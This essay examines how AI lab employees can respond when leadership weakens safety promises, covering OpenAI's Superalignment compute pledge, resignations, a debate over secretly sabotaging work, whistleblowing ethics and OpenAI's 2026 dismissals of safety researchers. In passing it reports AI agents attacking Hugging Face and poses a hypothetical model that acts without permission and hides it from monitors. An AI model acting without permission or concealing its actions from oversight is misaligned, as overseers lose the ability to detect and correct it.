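In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this problem over the next four years. In the same announcement, it invited researchers to join the team, so the promise was also a recruiting offer.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work. When Jan Leike resigned that month, he said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. OpenAI has since disbanded the team.

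The promise was also vaguer than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. Staff could have understood the promise as 20,000 chips from the start, or as fewer at first, rising to 20,000 by the fourth year. If the company later had 400,000 chips, the full 20,000 would have been only 5% of the total. Leadership could therefore have refused many requests without clearly breaking the promise, at least in the first year.

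Shah's objection is weak here because computing power is useful for almost any kind of safety research. The team could have changed its methods every six months without anyone needing to change the promise. Leadership could still have argued that products or other safety work needed the chips more. But leadership had attracted researchers with the promise, and owed them an open explanation if it wanted to withdraw it.

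The team's members were also among the few who could tell that the chips weren't arriving. They had a good case for pressing early, while OpenAI still wanted credit for the announcement. They could have asked leadership to turn the 20% into a number of chips for each quarter and to report to the board how many the team had received. If leadership had refused, they would have learned within months what the public learned almost a year later.

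### Which promises should staff defend?

| What the company promised | Example | What could justify a change | How strongly staff should resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| To use a particular method | Train models on alignment research | Evidence that another method works better | Least, if the researchers who know the subject agree |
| To achieve an outcome | Release no model without a strong argument that it is safe | Rivals who would make the world more dangerous if the company waited | Strongly, unless leadership can show that the change goes no further than this reason requires |
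| To follow a procedure | Let outsiders review risk reports | A replacement that lets people check at least as much | Strongly |
| To be honest | Tell staff and the public about risks and changed promises | Almost nothing, though the company may keep some technical details secret | Most strongly |

Staff have the strongest grounds to resist when leadership weakens a promise to be honest. A competitor's progress may justify releasing a model early, but it doesn't justify telling recruits that the company will pause when leadership has decided it won't. Employees can often prove dishonesty by comparing a public statement with an internal document, and they rarely need to know about leadership's talks with governments or rivals to do so.

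Procedures come next, because they let people check whether the company is keeping its other promises. An employee who accepts every reason for version 3.0 could still object to a procedure that has been dropped or starts too late. Anthropic requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and the company has also removed important details from the public version. Karnofsky says the company wants regular reviews as soon as possible, but has little experience with them and finds it hard to identify reviewers without conflicts of interest. He also says the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower, and that it is this high partly because the company ran short of time.

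Lowering that threshold would have been a better demand than restoring the old pause. It is specific, staff could check whether leadership had done it, and it wouldn't have required Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued. Reviewers with no stake in the company could also have relieved some of the pressure on its own testers. But an unfair review could damage the company, which might be unable to answer without revealing secrets.

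The effects of weakening a safety promise are hard for staff to judge, because they seldom know what rivals will do, but they can check whether the change fits leadership's reason for it. If Anthropic can't promise to pause because its rivals would overtake it, it should still be able to promise a delay when it is well ahead, and version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy includes that promise. If a later version dropped it, the argument about rivals wouldn't explain the change, and staff would have good reason to resist.

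Staff can resist a weakened promise only if they notice the change. Anthropic had published three more versions of the policy by May 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Small revisions attract much less attention than a rewrite, but any of them could alter the promise an employee cares about most. The company publishes marked-up copies of most new versions, so a few colleagues could share the work of reading them. Employees who have told recruits or friends about a promise have a particular reason to check for changes, because they may need to tell those people about them.

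## Should someone who has lost confidence leave, or stay and resist?

An employee may read the latest revision of a safety policy, or watch another launch go ahead despite good objections, and conclude that leadership no longer deserves their help. They can then resign, quietly or publicly, or stay and try to limit the damage. Some people have also argued for staying and secretly doing poor work.

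### What followed earlier departures

The departures that led to Anthropic's founding had the largest consequences. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 with a few colleagues and co-founded the new company in 2021, as Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* recounts. According to Scripps News, the founders cited concerns about how OpenAI was governed. Several of them had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT, so they left with skills that very few people had. At their own company they could write the rules, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. But the founders also gave OpenAI a strong competitor. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026.

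Critics of Anthropic say that its safety research does not make up for how much its researchers have sped up AI. One employee strongly disagreed, replying that if they had shared that view, they would have quit and spoken out years ago. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI. They might have made OpenAI more careful, or they might have lost the same arguments and had no company of their own.

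Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 had a more mixed result. He wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and his complaint about computing power helped the public learn that the Superalignment team wasn't getting the 20% share it had been promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team instead of giving it the computing power. Leike joined Anthropic the same month and continued his safety research there, but OpenAI no longer had a senior person whose job was to demand what it had promised.

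In February 2026 two researchers resigned publicly within days of each other. Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, where he worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* reported that he saw the same pressures in himself and in wider society, and that he planned to study poetry. Sharma named no decision he thought was wrong, so leadership had nothing specific to answer or change.

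Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over a much more specific concern, advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote in The New York Times that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and careers, and that an advertising business built on those conversations would have reasons to influence users in ways nobody yet understood. Scripps News reported her warning that OpenAI might already be giving up its principles to keep people using the product. Readers could check what OpenAI did about advertising, whereas nobody could check whether Anthropic's values governed its actions. Still, neither resignation seems to have changed a company decision.

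Most people who leave a lab over safety say much less. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has talked to many of them. He says most left because they found the work unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere, and most haven't directly criticised their former employer. Another participant in the discussion counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Tom Cunningham, an economist, criticised OpenAI internally before he left. Landymore reported that he sent colleagues a message accusing the company of turning his research team into a propaganda arm. His colleagues therefore heard a specific charge from someone who knew the work, and he didn't have to make a public announcement.

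### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pretraining, mostly at OpenAI. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious, according to CTV News. Four months later, on 8 September, he announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry.

Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully taken in what was at stake for civilisation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports his view that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company shouldn't settle in its internal chats. He was hopeful about agreements between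 American labs, but thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. He urged other researchers to consider whether to carry on with their work or call for different conditions.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon had called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, but hadn't called it fake. The next day Coxon said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners in the future. So he was reporting what his colleagues believed and predicting what the race would make them do, rather than accusing Anthropic of breaking a rule.

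Coxon told The New York Times that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had increased his concern, but that his decision to leave was "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped". He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned OpenAI shares. In November he called them "blood money" but admitted that he liked money, then promised a few days later to give their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Owning shares in a rival could in principle bias someone against Anthropic, but Coxon had accused both companies.

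Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The Irish Times reported that one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that it was "what we've all been saying", and another that Coxon had taken the group chat public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to develop such a plan. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Julie Steele of OpenAI said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

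Hubinger accepted Coxon's description of the danger but kept his job. As Stanciuc observed, the two disagreed about whether the risk of a less worried company taking the lead is a good enough reason to keep working. Coxon's resignation therefore can't settle whether people who share his fears should leave.

Altman offered that week to slow down alongside rival labs and said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. On Saturday, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, which Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

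Coxon probably accelerated a campaign that already existed. Since the attack on Hugging Face in July, employees at several labs had been meeting to discuss what to do, and he gave them an occasion to press their executives for a pause. He almost certainly caused Hubinger and Marks to speak when they did, since both were replying to him.

Coxon had less influence on the executives' statements. Two days before he resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing ahead whatever the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause, and Amodei had signed the July statement. Amodei may have written his 3,800-word essay in the four days after Coxon's posts, or he may have started it earlier and chosen that Saturday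 because people were paying attention. There is no sign that the resignation stopped any training. On 28 August, OpenAI had begun training a model much more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, and it told reporters so on the day Coxon quit.

| Who left | Main reason given | What followed | What the lab lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, 2020–21 | How OpenAI was governed | A rival lab with its own safety framework | Several of its best researchers |
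| Jan Leike, 2024 | Products came before safety; too little computing power | Publicity about a broken promise; OpenAI disbanded his team | A leader of its long-term safety work |
| Mrinank Sharma, 2026 | Pressure to set values aside | News coverage, but no known change | The head of safeguards research |
| Zoë Hitzig, 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Public debate, but no known change | An internal critic of advertising |
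| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | The race to superintelligence | Colleagues spoke out; staff pressed for a pause | A pretraining researcher |

Coxon was much less senior than Leike or Sharma, so rank doesn't explain why his resignation had more effect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why it spread when so many earlier warnings hadn't. Timing is a likely reason, because AI agents had broken into real companies that summer. Replies from two team leaders who still work at the company must also have helped, since a newspaper can't dismiss them as cranks as easily as it can one departing employee. So a resignation may achieve most when colleagues who stay are willing to confirm the concerns behind it.

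Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff should object loudly and sometimes quit and speak out. He thinks companies fear that their employees will conclude they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. A small readership is enough to have this effect. If 50 people whom a lab wants to hire read a former employee's reasons for quitting and ten of them turn the lab down, executives will notice. But this could backfire if those ten are the most cautious candidates.

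### What the lab loses when a safety researcher leaves

Coxon's job was to train more powerful models, so his departure slowed the work he feared, if only slightly. When someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour leaves, the lab may launch the same models with worse testing. A pretraining engineer who has lost confidence in leadership therefore has a much stronger reason to leave than a tester does.

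Shlegeris argues for staying even at a careless company. He imagines a rushed lab whose leadership occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take seriously the danger that its own models might work against it. Ten employees are really concerned. They have little influence over leadership, but staff are fairly free to start their own projects. The ten can add protections that need few resources and don't get in anyone's way, so the company finds it easier to let them carry on than to fire them. They can also collect evidence of misbehaviour that might persuade others, and do research that more careful labs can use. He thinks a lab could easily end up in this position if powerful AI arrives soon, and that too much planning assumes a responsible company with a comfortable lead.

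A company with ten people doing this work loses a tenth of them when one leaves. A company with 200 loses half a percent, and somebody else will probably take over the most important tasks. So Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a lab with very few safety staff, depending on their skills, but he doesn't apply the argument to Anthropic, where many others would try to put sensible protections in place.

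Rohin Shah thought the ten would achieve much less than this. In his experience at Google, almost every useful measure affects someone's workflow, and even finding out how a system works means bothering busy colleagues. He accepted that the ten might be able to monitor the company's internal use of its models by checking records afterwards instead of interrupting the work. Shah and Shlegeris also disagreed about how much computing power the ten would get. A proportional share for ten out of 1,000 researchers would be 1%, and Shlegeris suggested 3%. Shah guessed 0.3%, because the company would value their work less, but thought that was enough for useful research. He also expected ten safety researchers picked at random to accomplish little, though he thought a well-chosen ten might do something.

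Staying also helps the company in ways the employee may not want. A recruiter can point to the safety team when a worried candidate asks questions, and the company can cite the team's papers when a senator does. Safety work can also help the company commercially. If a researcher stops the model from changing files without permission, customers will trust it with longer jobs, and the company will have more money to train the next one. People who stay can reduce the benefit to the company's reputation by telling candidates and the public what they think, as Hubinger did. They can't easily avoid the commercial benefit, because making a product safer often makes it better.

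Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead an infrastructure team there, described how good intentions can make it easier to justify compromising on safety, because employees who think their lab is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) recalls being disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would make a decision that risked falling behind. Zarkesh left quietly and published the letter three months later, after hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, AI safety researchers and journalists had strengthened doubts that began inside the company.

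This suggests that people inside a lab underestimate the case against it. But new acquaintances may also have influenced Zarkesh, since people who seek out a former Anthropic employee are probably more critical of Anthropic than average. An employee would get much of the same perspective from a month of leave and 20 conversations with thoughtful critics, without having to quit.

An employee deciding whether to leave should first work out whether they object to particular safety measures or distrust the people in charge. A former OpenAI employee said that distrust of leadership had been a significant reason for leaving, while bad safety policies hadn't. If the policies had been the reason, this person would first have tried harder to find out what security measures OpenAI had and made specific objections inside the company. A company can address an objection to a safety measure by improving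 the measure, but distrust is harder to repair because each new promise comes from the same people.

Someone who stays can still leave later, perhaps with better evidence, while someone who leaves can rarely return. This is a reason to wait a while, but it applies equally every month and so could justify staying indefinitely. An employee who stays to do something useful can write down the goal and a date, such as getting a monitor running by June. If the monitor still isn't running in June and leadership is the reason, the case for staying is much weaker.

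### Should an employee secretly stop doing good work?

In early 2026, after OpenAI agreed to its Pentagon contract, some people said its employees had a moral duty to quit. One forum post didn't go that far, arguing only that they were "obligated to stop doing good work". Its author said they could keep their salaries and put in less effort, and asked why they should care if OpenAI eventually fired them. The main charge was that Altman favoured letting the government force private companies to provide whatever services it wanted. A critic replied that Altman had repeatedly and publicly opposed the government's punishment of Anthropic, and that such a serious proposal needed much better evidence.

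The strongest objections to sabotage were about honesty. One critic said that every agreement contains an unwritten promise not to use it to harm the other side. In the critic's view, employees break that promise every day if they pretend to do their jobs while trying to make the work fail, and quitting over a disagreement requires far less justification than staying and secretly doing damage. The critic allowed that sabotage might be right in some cases, but said that thinking an employer unethical is far too low a bar, because if everyone used it, nobody could rely on anyone they disagreed with.

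Someone more sympathetic to the post answered that an employee agrees to do certain work for pay and doesn't promise to pursue the company's interests or the chief executive's idea of them. Contracts, in this view, exist so that people don't have to rely on unspoken expectations. They added that OpenAI had recruited people with the mission of benefiting all of humanity, so an employee who resists a harmful project is perhaps more faithful to the agreement than leadership is. Another reply said that leadership had broken the agreement first by turning a charitable project into a business that served the military.

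When leaders break their promises, employees might no longer owe them loyalty but still have no right to lie. An employee who thinks the company has abandoned its mission can say so and stop helping. Another critic made this point by distinguishing benevolence, which means trying to do good, from trustworthiness, which means dealing fairly even with people one doesn't want to help. The two can conflict when someone has promised to do harm and has no honourable way out. But OpenAI employees can resign at any time, and most could earn a decent living elsewhere.

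Resigning ends the employee's own part in the harm but may do nothing to stop it, so being able to quit doesn't completely answer the case for resistance. In Raz's example, George deliberately runs a chemical weapons factory badly for the Nazis. He would save nobody by handing it to an efficient successor, and few people would blame him for lying to the Nazis. But George knows what the weapons are for and can't appeal to anyone, whereas a lab employee is usually much less certain of the harm and can still complain to leadership and the board or speak publicly.

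Three kinds of behaviour got mixed up in the argument:

| Behaviour | What leadership knows | Main moral problem |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal: telling a manager "I won't work on this" | Everything it needs to reassign or dismiss the employee | Colleagues may have to do the work instead |
| Working to the letter of the contract: doing what it requires and nothing extra | That the employee has stopped volunteering, if anyone looks | It becomes deceit if the employee pretends to be doing their best |
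| Deceit: spoiling work, hiding faults or falsifying results | Nothing, or something false | Others act on what they wrongly believe |

Open refusal is the easiest form of resistance to defend, and it can be effective. If six of the eight people who know how to build a feature decline to build it, leadership has to persuade them, find others or drop the feature. The six accept that they may lose their jobs, which also shows that they are serious. Working to the letter of the contract is fair if the employee is honest about it when asked. One participant in the debate thought it probably justified when an employer is evil, and noted that few employees devote themselves to maximising profits anyway. But working to the letter is a weak protest, because a manager may think the employee is just tired.

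Deceit has practical problems too. One critic argued that if OpenAI's staff secretly slowed its progress, Google DeepMind or xAI might win the race, which would be an improvement only if that company were safer. The critic also thought that sabotaging alignment research would be among the worst things anyone could do, since OpenAI might then build a very powerful system that nobody could control. The post's author replied that slowing OpenAI was in everyone's interest, including its employees'. That may be true, but an employee who is sure of it can argue for it openly, and colleagues can then point out what the argument misses.

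### When is a leak justified?

Suppose a tester finds that monitoring misses a third of the serious cases in which a new model acts without permission and hides it. Leadership is about to state in a public report that monitoring catches nearly all of them, and will launch the model in two weeks. May the tester send the results to a regulator or a journalist, and does the tester have to?

The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known answer, which he developed by considering engineers who worked on dangerous cars. He thought employees may blow the whistle outside their company if three conditions hold. The company's product or policy must threaten serious and considerable harm to the public. The employee must have reported the threat to their immediate superior. If the superior does nothing effective, the employee must also have tried the other routes inside the company, going as far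 as the board if necessary. Employees have a duty to blow the whistle only if they also have documents that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, with a chance of success that is worth the personal risk.

The tester can meet most of these conditions. They can tell a manager, file a formal complaint and write to a director within a week, and the test results are good documentary evidence. The harm is harder to establish. A car engineer can estimate deaths from past crashes, but the tester knows only how often the model misbehaves and how often monitoring misses it. If De George's first condition required near certainty, nobody could justify warning of a kind of disaster that had never happened. It makes more sense to weight the harm by its probability. Even a 1% chance that the model shuts down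 a hospital's computers is serious, unlike a 30% chance that it deletes a few holiday photographs.

Whether the leak meets De George's last condition depends on who receives it. A regulator with the power to delay the launch could bring about the change directly, but by the end of 2026 few American officials had such power over AI models. A journalist could embarrass the company into correcting its report. If neither seems likely to achieve anything, De George would still permit the leak but wouldn't require it.

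Michael Davis, another philosopher, objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this approach doesn't fit many real whistleblowers, who often reveal wrongdoing that has already happened and prevent nothing. Roger Boisjoly, for example, testified about the *Challenger* launch after the crew had died, yet most people think he was right to testify. Davis therefore based the duty on complicity, the whistleblower's own part in the wrong. He argued that people must reveal what they know when they learned it through their work for a legitimate organisation that they belong to voluntarily, and when they believe both that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that their work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

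The tester has a stronger duty to speak under Davis's test than under De George's. The false report is based on the tester's own work, and publishing it is a serious wrong even if the model never hurts anybody. The tester doesn't have to show that a disclosure will stop the launch. Resigning quietly wouldn't remove the duty, because the company would still be using the results to mislead people. But the tester has to be right, so they should first ask whether a later test supports leadership's figure.

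Davis's theory oddly implies that someone in the sales department who came across the same results would have a weaker duty because they had contributed less to the report, even if they could prevent just as much harm. De George's conditions treat the two employees alike because they depend on the harm and the evidence. His account seems better for deciding who may warn the public of a catastrophe, and Davis's for deciding who has to correct a lie.

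Both justify much less if leadership publishes the true figure and launches anyway. The tester may think the launch is reckless, but no fact is hidden, so the tester can argue against it publicly without leaking anything. Coxon was in roughly this position. He mostly reported what his colleagues believed, and two of them then said it under their own names.

Even a justified leak should reveal no more than necessary. The tester could disclose the miss rate and the false sentence in the report but leave out the instructions that make the model misbehave, because a criminal could use them. Neither philosopher's conditions account for the unilateralist's curse, so the tester should also find out who else has seen the results and why they have kept quiet. They may know of a later test, or each may be waiting for someone else to speak.

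## What does acting against the company cost, and who pays?

A company that discovers a leak may suspect the wrong people, or punish employees for contacts they thought were part of their job. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Whether they broke any rule is in dispute, and all three deny acting against the company.

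### The dismissals of October 2026

Korbak and Balesni studied monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing from the reasoning it writes as it works. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let the AI-testing organisation METR investigate, with Korbak as its technical contact. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help read the agents' records.

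On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began to look for the source. According to a Wall Street Journal report, carried in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

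OpenAI has explained the firings only in general terms. It claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct but didn't describe it, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reported that OpenAI told NPR the three researchers had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* (Financial Express) includes a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had described. They also wrote that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it generally kept employment matters private.

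The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for firing them. Korbak says the head of safety told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had said wrong or when. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was actually fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

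Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He had been working on an agreement between companies not to adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he had permission to discuss this with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, and says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, told the executive within minutes. OpenAI later told the Journal it had no problem with the access itself. It also said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

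OpenAI may know something damaging that it can't publish without revealing a secret. But it could have told the researchers privately, because they already knew the company's secrets. They say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Wiblin thinks the reasons OpenAI gave were probably pretexts, since they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings took place at the same time. That is suspicious, but a single leak inquiry could turn up three separate breaches. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to reporters. Balesni wrote that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation by paranoid, sleep-deprived people, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

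On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to keep its models monitorable, and to say clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's research leaders agreed with the recommendations but stood by the dismissals.

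Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions, including what the researchers had shared and with whom. They asked for answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire staff who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and from 3 January 2027 they will be able to subpoena documents (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), so more evidence may come out.

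### An earlier case

In April 2024 OpenAI fired researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported for The Information. According to NDTV, Aschenbrenner said the "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. The company objected to a line about planning for AGI, or human-level AI, by 2027 or 2028. Futurism's *Puppet Masters* recounted that he hadn't thought this was sensitive because Altman said similar things in public.

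Aschenbrenner had also complained to the board about security. He said OpenAI's human resources department then gave him a formal warning, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. By his account, OpenAI later told him that this complaint was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI said it disagreed with how he described its work. Zvi Mowshowitz found the story alarming but cautioned that it was only Aschenbrenner's side.

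Aschenbrenner and Korbak had each shared work with outside experts, and each believed that an earlier warning was the real reason for his dismissal. Aschenbrenner's claim is more direct, because he says OpenAI told him the warning mattered, while Korbak is guessing at the company's motive.

Later events support both Aschenbrenner's worry and OpenAI's strictness. Staff had been warning leadership about weak internal security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. On 13 October 2026, the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. OpenAI may therefore have had a spy on its staff, and not every worry its leadership has about leaks is an excuse to silence critics.

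In a third dispute, which did not involve leaks, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026. The campaign group Demand Progress said in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026) that she had also warned that protections against child exploitation were too weak. According to KFGO, OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

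All these people had raised concerns before they lost their jobs, but that proves little. Suppose a lab dismisses four of its 200 safety staff a year for ordinary misconduct. Raising concerns is part of their job, so all four will probably have raised some. A better test would be how OpenAI treated people who committed the same breach but hadn't criticised anything. If ten other employees used disappearing messages with outsiders and were only reminded of the rules, Korbak's suspicion would look much stronger.

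### What usually happens to people who speak up

The best-known figures on retaliation come from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about a sixth of them, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. In 82% of cases where the employee was named, the employee said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had their responsibilities changed significantly. Many had to change industries.

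The 82% figure comes from a small number of people, most of whom reported their own experiences, who had exposed serious fraud under their own names. It therefore doesn't give the chance of retaliation for anyone who objects to a launch. A researcher who argues with a manager about test results does something much milder, and probably has better job prospects than an accountant whose old industry now avoids them. But the fraud cases usually involved suspected crimes, while a reckless launch may be legal, so the researcher may have less legal protection.

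Dyck and colleagues also found that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. In healthcare, where employees who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, they exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Lab employees who own shares have the opposite incentive, because a damaging disclosure can lower the value of their shares.

Most retaliation is probably much milder than dismissal. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), management researcher Ethan Burris compared challenging voice, which aims to change an accepted policy or practice, with supportive voice, which aims to preserve it. In a field study and two experiments, managers rated employees who spoke up in challenging ways as worse performers and were less willing to back their ideas. They also saw these employees as less loyal and more threatening.

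This is another reason to base an objection on a standard that leadership has already accepted. A researcher who asks for a delay because the model doesn't yet meet the company's safety policy is defending that policy, and will probably face milder consequences than one who asks for the same delay because the policy is too weak.

Burris also worked on a study, led by James Detert, of 801 employees in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units did better when employees took their ideas to a leader who could act on them, and worse when they took them to coworkers who couldn't. This is only a correlation, and people in badly run units may complain to each other because their manager won't listen. Credit unions are also very different from AI labs, but the finding fits the idea that dissent does a company less harm when it quickly reaches someone with the power to decide.

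### What the employee loses

An employee who is fired loses their salary and any shares that haven't vested. If a researcher has $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, being fired after 18 months costs them $2.5 million. Someone who resigns at the same point loses the same amount, but can choose the date and prepare for it. OpenAI's old exit agreements, which it dropped in 2024, could have cost people their vested shares as well.

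An employee who joined to make AI safer may mind losing influence more. Korbak was in the middle of the most important outside investigation OpenAI had ever allowed, and after his dismissal he could no longer see the company's records or advise it on what to show METR. Balesni lost his position at one of the companies whose agreement he was trying to secure.

Employees can also lose influence without being fired. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that at least four people known for their safety concerns appear not to have signed, and that all four were gone by mid-May 2024. They may have lost influence because they hadn't signed, or distrust of leadership may have led them both not to sign and to leave. OpenAI is known to have fired only one of the four, Aschenbrenner, who thought it was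 because of his security complaint.

Wang also complained of a loss that is harder to measure, writing that colleagues were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three. Someone accused of a breach of trust can't answer the accusation without knowing the specifics. They can only deny everything, and the next employer may wonder what really happened.

### What colleagues lose

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He isn't a neutral witness, and OpenAI says critical debates happen there every day. But his colleagues' fear would make sense even if OpenAI's decision was right, because they don't know what the three did.

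Suppose a researcher thinks a frank message to an outside evaluator carries a 1% chance of dismissal, and dismissal would cost the researcher $2 million. The expected cost to the researcher is $20,000, while most of the benefit goes to other people, so many researchers will send something shorter and less frank, or nothing. If OpenAI published a rule that staff may discuss test results but not model design with evaluators on approved channels, the chance of an accidental breach might fall to nearly zero.

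Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, and that conduct it had considered normal one month seemed to be grounds for dismissal the next. OpenAI says its policies were clear. If Korbak and colleagues are right, cautious employees can't protect themselves by obeying the rules, because they don't know which rules leadership will apply later.

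The company had a similar reputation in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was fit to publish, according to Fortune (2024). That June, current and former lab employees asked for protection if they went public, arguing that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. The fear that colleagues describe in 2026 may therefore predate the dismissals.

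### What the company loses

Leaders who fear leaks can tell fewer people by holding smaller meetings, restricting other teams' access to code and no longer writing things down. UA.News reported that OpenAI staff who could see the source code could look at the technical details of many projects that weren't theirs, although the company said it kept its most sensitive work separate. Tighter access would make theft harder, but a safety researcher might then learn about a new design that is harder to monitor only after the company had built a model around it.

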